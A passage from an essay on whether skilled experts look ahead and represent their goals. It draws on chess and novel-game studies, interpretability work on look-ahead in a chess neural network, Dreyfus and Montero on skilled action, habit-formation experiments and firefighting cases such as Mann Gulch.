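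The researchers picked two positions that came up thousands of times on Lichess. Searching brought no benefit in one and raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in the other. In games with longer time limits, players thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger where searching could help, and their moves improved only there. Weaker players gained most from the extra time, while stronger players already played well at the fastest speed and still improved somewhat. In the position where searching didn't help, strong players decided faster than weak ones.

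Two positions are a small sample, but an earlier study by Evan Russek and colleagues found a similar pattern across a large set of online games. Players thought longer when doing so helped more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. Part of expertise may therefore be a sense of when the first idea is good enough. Klein's commanders could have had the same sense. An officer who sends a crew into an ordinary house fire without deliberating may be able to look ahead but have no reason to.

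### Games nobody has played before

Chess masters rarely meet a position of an unfamiliar kind, so another group of researchers invented new games to see what people do without stored patterns. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) asked people to think about a game for about a minute and then judge how fair and how much fun it would be. The larger study by Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, used 121 games and more than 1,000 participants. The games resembled noughts and crosses, but the researchers changed the board, the number of pieces a player could place in a turn, or the rule for winning. In some, the first player to make a line lost.

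The researchers compared people's judgments with those of a simple program called the Intuitive Gamer. The program looks only one move ahead. It chooses moves partly at random, favoring those that bring it closer to winning or block its opponent. To judge whether a game is fair, it simulates about six games against itself and checks which side tends to win.

This program explained 81% of the variation in people's judgments of who would win, about as much as any model could, given how much the participants differed. A version that searched about five moves deep explained 65%, and one that moved at random explained 47%. The fit also got worse when the researchers removed the program's preference for moves that served its goal.

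People seemed to think much the same way when they played. Another 302 participants played 40 of the new games, plus noughts and crosses, against each other, one round of each game. The one-step program predicted their moves best in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and in some games where making a line meant losing. Late in a game, programs that searched further did about as well as the one-step program, perhaps because fewer squares were left to think about.

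These participants were not experts, and the games were new combinations of familiar parts, since nearly everyone has tried to make a line of pieces before. Within those limits, the results go against the idea that people handle new problems without any search. The participants could not draw a good move from practice, so they had to work from the rules, which defined winning. They searched toward that goal, though very shallowly.

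The researchers in the two sets of studies used different programs to estimate how many moves ahead people look, so their results can't be combined to show that people begin with one move and reach five or six with practice. Van Opheusden's participants already had an estimated depth of about five moves in their first session.

### Look-ahead in a network with no search program

A chess network can play well without a search program, but it might still have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in the network from Leela Chess Zero. The network normally works with a search program, which they switched off. It then takes in a position, passes it once through 15 layers of calculation, and gives a probability for each legal move.

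The researchers used two methods to study what happens inside it:

- *Probing* means training a small separate program to read some fact from the network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it.
- *Intervention* means changing some of those numbers partway through the calculation. If the network's choice then changes, it was using them.

They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then checkmates with a rook. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the numbers for the square where the rook will later land should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

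To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on the changed position, copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original position, and let the calculation continue. When they did this for the square of the player's *second* move, the network became less likely to choose the right first move, with an average effect large enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the numbers for most other squares had a far smaller effect.

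Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of the later move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number there to zero cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also read off the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random settings, so the probe itself was not solving the puzzles.

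The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence, because they show that the network's first move depends on information about a later one. But the researchers chose puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb, so we can't tell how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

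Diogo Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question using 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly evenly split between two good lines of play. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it was weighing both. Cruz also found traces of moves as far as seven steps ahead, counting both sides, though they were faint at that distance. He says he can't definitively tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

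That distinction may matter less for the question about experts than it seems. The network learned to imitate the choices of a search program, so it could have stored both good moves and some way of working out where moves lead, much as a commander can learn the habit of asking what could go wrong.

Looking ahead does not always determine the move. In a study of the same network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) translated the contents of each layer into a choice of move. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final layer gave a wrong one, so an observer who saw only the network's moves would have concluded that it had missed the answer. Probes and interventions like those of Jenner and colleagues showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. The right move was usually a sacrifice, but the network usually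 played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted its internal numbers away from a preference for safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

### What a report of "no search" is worth

Researchers can't copy numbers from one fire into a commander's memory of another, so they have to rely more on what he says. How reliable his report is depends partly on when he gives it. Gobet's chess masters mentioned 58 positions on average while thinking aloud, so people notice and describe a good deal of deliberate look-ahead as it happens. A player who thinks aloud and mentions no look-ahead therefore gives fairly good evidence that they did not deliberately look far ahead. A commander's account given months after a fire is weaker evidence.

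A fire officer's report is weak evidence about look-ahead he never noticed. Nobody has fitted a search program to commanders' decisions as van Opheusden and colleagues did with moves in a game, and we can't learn what happens in his brain from the inner workings of a neural network. In some cases the report is probably true. When the first idea is also the best one, as in the chess position where searching brought no benefit, an expert loses nothing by acting on it at once.

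To show that commanders look ahead without knowing it, one would need to find decisions that depend on distant consequences and that familiar patterns would get wrong. Suppose an officer keeps his crew away from the usual entrance because water from there would run into a cellar and later cut off the only way out. If he reliably avoided such entrances in buildings with unfamiliar layouts, and nothing about the entrances themselves looked wrong, recognition alone would be a poor explanation, even if he said he had simply known where to send the crew.

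## Do experts represent the ends they serve?

An expert who never looks ahead may still have an end in mind, like the firefighter who turns the other way when she hears that the large pump is dry. Hubert Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, denied that skilled people need to have an end in mind. If he is right, some competent agents do not represent their ends at all.

### Skilled action without a represented goal

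Dreyfus built on the work of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist (a philosopher who starts from how experience seems to the person having it). Dreyfus described five stages in learning a skill. On a motorway exit, a competent driver considers his speed and the road surface, concludes that he is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake. A proficient driver sees at once that he is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert eases off the pedal without having to decide.

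Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. Beginners try to watch the ball and keep the racket at the right angle. When an expert is playing well, it feels as if the ball, the court and the running opponent draw the arm into position. The player senses a tension when something is off and relief as the swing corrects it, but can't say what the ideal swing would be. Dreyfus borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble. Each bit of the film responds only to the forces next to it, and the whole film ends up as a sphere, although nothing in the soap represents a sphere.

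This leaves a puzzle, which Dreyfus illustrates with the children's game in which one player guides another by calling "hot" or "cold". The searcher doesn't know where the object is, but the caller must. If nothing in an expert's head represents the goal, what signals whether the expert is getting closer to it?

Dreyfus found an answer in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied the brains of rabbits. In Freeman's theory, past successes and failures change the connections between neurons. When the animal meets a similar situation, its brain activity behaves like a ball on hilly ground, tending to roll towards the nearest low point. The animal's resulting movements bring the activity closer to that point. The slope under the ball is enough to guide it downhill, so the brain doesn't need to represent where the low point is.

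The theory explains how an action can end in the right place without the brain representing that place. It explains less well what happens when only the desired result changes. Suppose a tennis coach is playing a nervous child. A ball arrives that she would hit into the far corner in a match, and she pats it back to the child's racket. The ball and the court are the same, but her swing changes because she wants a different result.

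Dreyfus could reply that the coach's brain is in a different state before the ball arrives. He says that a network's response depends on its prior state as well as its perceptual input, and he compares that state to the expectations and perspective an expert brings to a situation. But if the state concerns the result she is after, and changing it changes what she does, then it fits the definition of a represented end. The state might instead be a "gentle" style of play with no particular result attached, but that would be harder to believe of a coach who lands the ball on a towel the first time anyone asks her to.

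Dreyfus argues only against represented ends that take the form of propositions, or that a person could at least in principle bring to mind. He allows that one of Freeman's low points could count as a representation in a very weak sense, because it carries past experience into action. His view is most convincing about details that no player could state, such as the exact angle of the racket. It is also convincing about some everyday behaviour. *Doing Without Representation* discusses people in a lift who shuffle until they are the customary distance apart, without planning to or knowing what that distance is.

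Dreyfus's own description of experts fits less well with the stronger claim. He writes that the expert "sees what needs to be achieved" as well as how to achieve it. He also says that people deliberate when their coping is blocked, which is roughly what Rasmussen thought about operators who have no rule for a situation. A commander at a fire unlike any he has known might well be blocked, so even on Dreyfus's account he could start thinking about his goals again.

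When grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee averaged seven and a half seconds a move, their typical error nearly doubled. This contradicts his claim that excellent chess players can move every five to ten seconds, or even faster, without playing seriously worse.

### What professionals think about while they perform

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, thinks Dreyfus is right about opening doors and driving to work but wrong about professionals. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *thought in action panpsychism and not using the f word*, she explained that a top athlete or dancer usually has some aspect of the performance consciously in mind, while other aspects are automatic. The conscious aspect might be as general as speed or as specific as the rotation of a hip.

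Dreyfus had said that the forces on the board draw a chess master to the right move. Montero tested this by asking four strong players, among them a retired international master, to think aloud during lightning games, in which each player has one minute in total. All four doubted that they could talk and play at that speed, but they talked almost without a break about the reasons for their moves, and afterwards they felt they had played as well as usual.

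The experiment had only four players, and Montero says it was too coarse to show whether talking slowed them down. It also doesn't prove that the reasons came before the moves, since a player might see a move, start to make it, and supply the reason while moving the piece. Still, players with no aims in mind would have had trouble producing a stream of reasons at that pace, so the result counts somewhat against Dreyfus.

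People who believe that thinking harms skilled performance often cite an experiment on jam by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. Students who had to explain their rankings of five jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only ranked them. Montero points out that the expert tasters could both rank the jams and explain their rankings. She also suggests that when a bad performance involves a lot of thinking, the bad performance may be causing the thinking, because it gives the performer something to think about.

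In earlier work on chess, Montero and a co-author argued that intuitive moves are rational because players can justify them. *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, a commentary on that work, argues that both this position and Dreyfus's are too extreme and that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search. Being able to justify a move is also weak evidence about the player's ends, since players can justify a move that came to mind for some other reason.

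In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose a theory they call meshed control, in which automatic processes handle much of the movement and thought handles strategy, with more thought needed as the task gets harder. They argue that this also explains two findings that seem to favour Dreyfus: a second task often doesn't disturb experts, and experts remember less about the movements they have just made. There is little reason to expect experts who are thinking about strategy to remember much about their movements.

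Competitive bouldering shows how strategy can work in an unfamiliar situation. In *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, Christensen and Bicknell (2022) describe how organizers build new climbing problems for each competition and give climbers only a few minutes to work them out. At the 2021 World Championships, climbers got up one wall in six different ways. Route setters don't always foresee the solutions, and climbers often describe the sport as highly cognitive. Each wall combines known parts in a new way, and all the climbers have the same end, but their means depend on their reach, strength and balance. It would be difficult to describe what such a climber is doing without mentioning the goal of reaching the top.

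Christensen and Bicknell's own evidence comes from mountain biking. Christensen had ridden for several years with a beginner's technique, and Bicknell, a far more experienced rider, taught him a new one. Christensen also changed bikes partway through. As he rode on rocky slopes and over logs, he kept reassessing his plan, changed it, and sometimes abandoned it. He understood one technique and thought he was using it, but he wasn't, until Bicknell pointed out the mistake. The study shows how much thinking can go into a fast physical skill, but its only subject was a learner who had helped devise the theory.

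Earlier, Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues had used two case studies in *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control* to argue that skilled riders can judge precisely how much of an outcome was their own doing. A rider who blames the trail for a bad landing must have some idea of the landing they were trying for. But all this evidence depends on what performers notice and report, and they might fail to notice an end that guides them or name one that plays no part in what they do.

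### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a test that doesn't depend on testimony. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed it for rats, and researchers call it *outcome devaluation*. It has three steps:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, spoil the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it feel sick after eating them.
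3. Put the rat back with the lever and count its presses, without giving it any pellets.

The last step leaves out the pellets so that the rat can't learn from tasting them that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If it presses less, it must be connecting the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new value. If it presses as much as before, the lever itself is triggering the response. The test distinguishes a represented end from a cached value, but it doesn't show whether the rat searches.

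After moderate training, rats pressed a lever less for food they no longer wanted, but after long training they kept pressing. This is the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. If it applied to people, a commander with 23 years' experience would very likely do some things out of habit, without representing the ends they serve. However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that even the result with rats doesn't always replicate.

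Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same thing in people in 2009. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

Other laboratories could not repeat this. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less flexible. Two used Tricomi's own task. In another, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a white shape on a screen warned of an electric shock to one wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one side, told the students, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. In a similar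 experiment with 72 people, the researchers used a loud noise in one ear instead of a shock, then removed one earpiece.

| What people were avoiding | Practice with each warning | Drop in pressing when the threat was gone | Drop in pressing when the threat remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 2 or 33 trials | 74% | 2% |
| Loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials | 79% | None |

The drops are averages across the training groups. In the experiment with noise, people who practised most, over two days, were if anything more flexible than those who had one long session. Most people in these studies behaved as if they were pressing the pedal to avoid something, and stopped when there was nothing to avoid.

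Two other groups later tried Tricomi's task and again found that extra training made no difference, but most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after either one day of training or three. Those researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, and after training they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Among the 107 students analysed, three days of training again produced no more habits than one, and most students adjusted to the change. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. When the team reanalysed the two snack studies, they found that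 people kept pressing more when the meal had done less to reduce their desire for the food.

Another way to test for habits is to reverse the link between action and reward, so that pressing the key now prevents the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test also failed to show habits forming with practice.

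People can form habits in the laboratory under the right conditions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, though the same people followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone app, which people used in their daily lives, made them less sensitive to a change in the outcome. But the most engaged users tended to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards.

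These results weaken the argument that experts stop representing their ends after long practice. Repetition alone does not easily make people indifferent to what an action achieves, and people who care about a task may keep track of its purpose however often they do it. The speed of a commander's decisions is also a weak reason to expect habits, since half a minute is far longer than anyone needs to suppress a key press.

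But nearly all the participants were practising simple responses for a few days, and 20 years of practice could have different effects. A test for experts would have to change the value of an outcome in their own work while everything they can see stays the same. A commander at a simulated house fire might be about to send in a search team when he hears by radio that the whole family is at a neighbour's house. If he holds the team back, he represents what the search was for, whereas if he still sends it, he is following a habit. The outfielder who lets a foul ball drop because a catch would lose the game passes a natural version of this test, at least if nobody tells him to do it.

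### When the goal of a fire changes

The fireground interviews contain many changes of goal, though no experiment of this kind. Klein and colleagues recorded how each officer's understanding of the situation developed. They counted a change only when new information shifted his goals or subgoals, because otherwise they would have had to record one every time anything happened. Most incidents had between three and five such changes, and few had more than ten. Incidents averaged about five decision points, so goals shifted almost as often as officers acted on a choice.

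An officer arrived at an apartment building expecting a rubbish fire in the basement. He saw no smoke from the front. He went down to the basement from the back and found the laundry chute, a shaft running up through the building, full of flames that had already passed the ceiling. He judged that his crew could contain the fire. Fire in a shaft travels upwards, and crews stop it by getting above it, so he sent a hose to the second floor.

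The fire was already past the third floor, and when he went round the building again, smoke was coming from under the roof at the front. He pictured how this could have happened. The flames must have reached the top of the shaft on the fourth floor, hit the ceiling, and spread along the hall towards the front. He now thought that trying to contain the fire would put the residents at great risk. His main goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, and he immediately called a second alarm to bring more crews to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairs clear.

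The stairs are the most telling detail. He had walked past them when he arrived, but they mattered little while he was trying to put out a fire at the back. Once he was trying to get people out, they became one of the most important parts of the building. If he represented his end, that would explain the change well, because the end would determine which features of the scene deserved attention.

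The officer saw new smoke in a new place, and he may instead have recognized a type of fire in which the usual response is to call for help and protect the stairs. The goal could then have been part of the description he gave later, without guiding his actions at the time. In Klein's model, recognition supplies the goal and the action together, so the model offers no easy way to distinguish these possibilities.

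The count has a similar weakness. The researchers found changes of goal because they looked for them, and they often had to infer what an officer was trying to do. The count also doesn't show how often an officer would have acted differently if only his goal had been different. The officer who sent a hose in through the front of a house said he might have attacked from the back if the house had been empty or not worth saving. That comes closer to answering the question, but it is his own account of a hypothetical case, and nobody observed him in one.

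The 2015 video study by Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey is better evidence of what commanders do. Helmet cameras recorded 33 incidents attended by commanders from six British fire services. The footage and the commanders' commentaries on it showed that they usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, without first forming a plan as official guidance assumed they would. The commanders also showed little sign of thinking ahead to the consequences. This was true at incidents with different levels of risk and time pressure, although a commander's experience made some difference.

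These commanders often acted without an explicit plan, but that would show they represented no end only if representing an end required such a plan. A commander who sees a person at a window and orders a ladder still has a purpose. The study is good evidence that planning is rarer than the manuals assumed, but it leaves open whether ends guided the actions commanders took without planning.

In the same year, Cohen-Hatton and Honey published three experiments that tried to get commanders to think explicitly about their goals. Some commanders had standard training, and others learned the Cardiff checklist, with its questions about goals, consequences and risk. In the first experiment, they dealt with a house fire, a road accident and a burning skip in virtual reality. The second staged the same three incidents on a training ground, and the third used a real fire in a building, with full crews.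 In all three, commanders with standard training tended to go straight from gathering information to acting, while those who had learned the questions were more likely to form an explicit plan first.

The questions in the training may have led commanders to state goals they already had, or to consider goals they would otherwise have missed. If they already had the goals, the questions mainly help the crew, who can't follow a purpose they haven't heard. If they sometimes lacked them, there is a safety risk, because an untrained commander may occasionally continue an action that no longer serves any purpose. Researchers could test this by making an action pointless partway through a simulated incident and seeing whether trained or untrained commanders abandon it sooner.

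### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

Recognition is a much less plausible explanation when the person has never seen the action before. On 5 August 1949, a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote forests, was walking down Mann Gulch in Montana when a wildfire cut off their way to the river. They turned and hurried up a steep, grassy slope with the fire gaining on them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped and lit the grass in front of him with a match. He called to the others to join him on the burnt ground, but none did. Dodge lay down in the ashes, and the main fire passed around him. Two men reached safety through a gap in the rocks at the top, and 13 died.

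Dodge's action looks like demanding means-ends reasoning. His men were trying to increase their distance from the fire, as in hill climbing, but they were losing the race. Dodge lit a second fire, which removed the fuel and so met a condition for surviving where he was, without increasing his distance from the first. At least one of the survivors could make no sense of this. Like the parent's phone call to the repair shop, it makes sense only as a step towards something else.

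The end by itself explains little, however, since all the men wanted to live but only Dodge thought of burning the grass. He stood out because he knew that fire can't burn the same grass twice and could use that knowledge while the flames were close behind him. People on the American plains had used escape fires long before, but Dodge said that nobody had taught him the idea, so for him it seems to have been a new combination of known parts. A strong desire to survive may even have made it harder for the others to stop running.

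We know what Dodge did more certainly than what he thought. The two other survivors saw him light the fire, and he could hardly have lived without it. Our account of his reasoning comes from his own testimony to a Forest Service inquiry less than two months later, when he said that lighting the fire had seemed the logical thing to do. By then he knew that it had worked and that 13 men were dead, and he had good reason to present his action as deliberate. One victim's father blamed Dodge's fire for the deaths. Dodge might have lit the grass hoping to slow the main fire and realized only afterwards that he could shelter in the burned area. He would still have had a goal, but he would have found the solution partly by acting and seeing what happened.

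The case is therefore fairly good evidence that an end guided a new action, but poor evidence about how he got from the end to the action. It is also a single case that became famous because it succeeded, and we have no testimony from foremen who tried something equally original and died.

### Goals that people discover along the way

Dodge knew his goal from the start, but in many kinds of work people don't. Klein has argued that such work doesn't fit the usual picture of planning, in which a person sets a goal, makes a plan, and changes the plan if something gets in the way. In 2007, he proposed the term *flexecution*, short for flexible execution, for work in which people also revise the goal, because they find out what they should be aiming at only by trying to achieve it.

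Suppose a town asks its fire chief to make an old district safer. He takes this to mean getting engines there faster and spends a year on it. The engines arrive two minutes sooner, but as many people die as before. He looks into the deaths and finds that smoke overcame most of the victims before anyone called the fire service, so he stops working on response times and starts fitting smoke alarms. He has changed his target because he now understands the task better, though someone who judged him by the original target would say he had abandoned it.

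The chief has learned something about the goal itself, whereas the officer at the laundry chute already knew that saving lives comes before saving a building, and learned from the new smoke which of the two was now at stake. Christensen's bike ride is a smaller example of the same flexibility. He and Bicknell use it to argue against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes an intention as something people mostly stop reconsidering once they have formed it. They think this description fits going to the library better than riding over a log, where the risk is high and new information keeps arriving.

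Flexecution is a problem for any theory that requires a competent agent to have its final target in place before it starts. It is less of a problem for the view that competence requires some represented end, because the chief had a definite target at each stage. He replaced the first because it was not making the district safer. That broad purpose was too vague for him to work out what to do from it, but he could still use it to see that he was failing. His case is also consistent with Soares's argument that an agent which changes its target at every surprise won't reliably reach the one it began with, since he kept returning to the same broad purpose.

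A follower of Dreyfus could instead say that the chief, much like the tennis player, sensed that things were not yet right and moved in the direction that felt better, without knowing where he would end up. That may be how it feels to clarify a goal. But the chief's sense that things were not right came from counting deaths, and a chief assigned a different task, such as lowering the district's insurance costs, could have been satisfied with the same figures.

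### Short-lived and lasting ends

The ends in these cases could be of two kinds. A *situational end*, such as getting everyone out of the apartment building or reaching the top of a climbing wall, comes from the situation or the person's role in it and lapses when the job is over. A *lasting end* stays with a person from one situation to another, and the person acts on it even when nothing in the situation calls for it. For example, someone who cares about preventing fire deaths might spend weekends campaigning for sprinklers.

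Most of the evidence concerns situational ends, and it supports fairly well the idea that people represent them. Most of the students stopped pressing the pedal when the shock was disconnected, although an hour earlier they had no goal of avoiding shocks from that machine. The officer at the apartment building adopted the goal of rescue within moments of seeing the smoke. In both cases, people quickly acquired or dropped an end and acted accordingly, which they could do without having the same end the next day.

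The evidence for lasting ends is weaker. The officer who put rescue first presumably keeps the same order of priorities from fire to fire, but those priorities belong to the job, and he would have learned them in training. Dreyfus accepts that people consciously want to become good at tennis, which takes years, but denies that they aim at the fine distinctions they learn on the way. The clearest evidence in the fireground interviews comes from the officer who would not break into an empty house during a gas leak because he cared what the public thought of firefighters. He had that concern before the leak, and it changed what he did.

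Studies of experts at work are poorly suited to finding more such cases, because they cover only the time from the alarm until the fire is out. In that period, a commander who deeply wants to save lives and one who is only doing the job well will give much the same orders. Their orders would differ if the role conflicted with the wish to save lives, for instance if a senior officer told a commander to abandon a search while the commander still believed that someone was inside.
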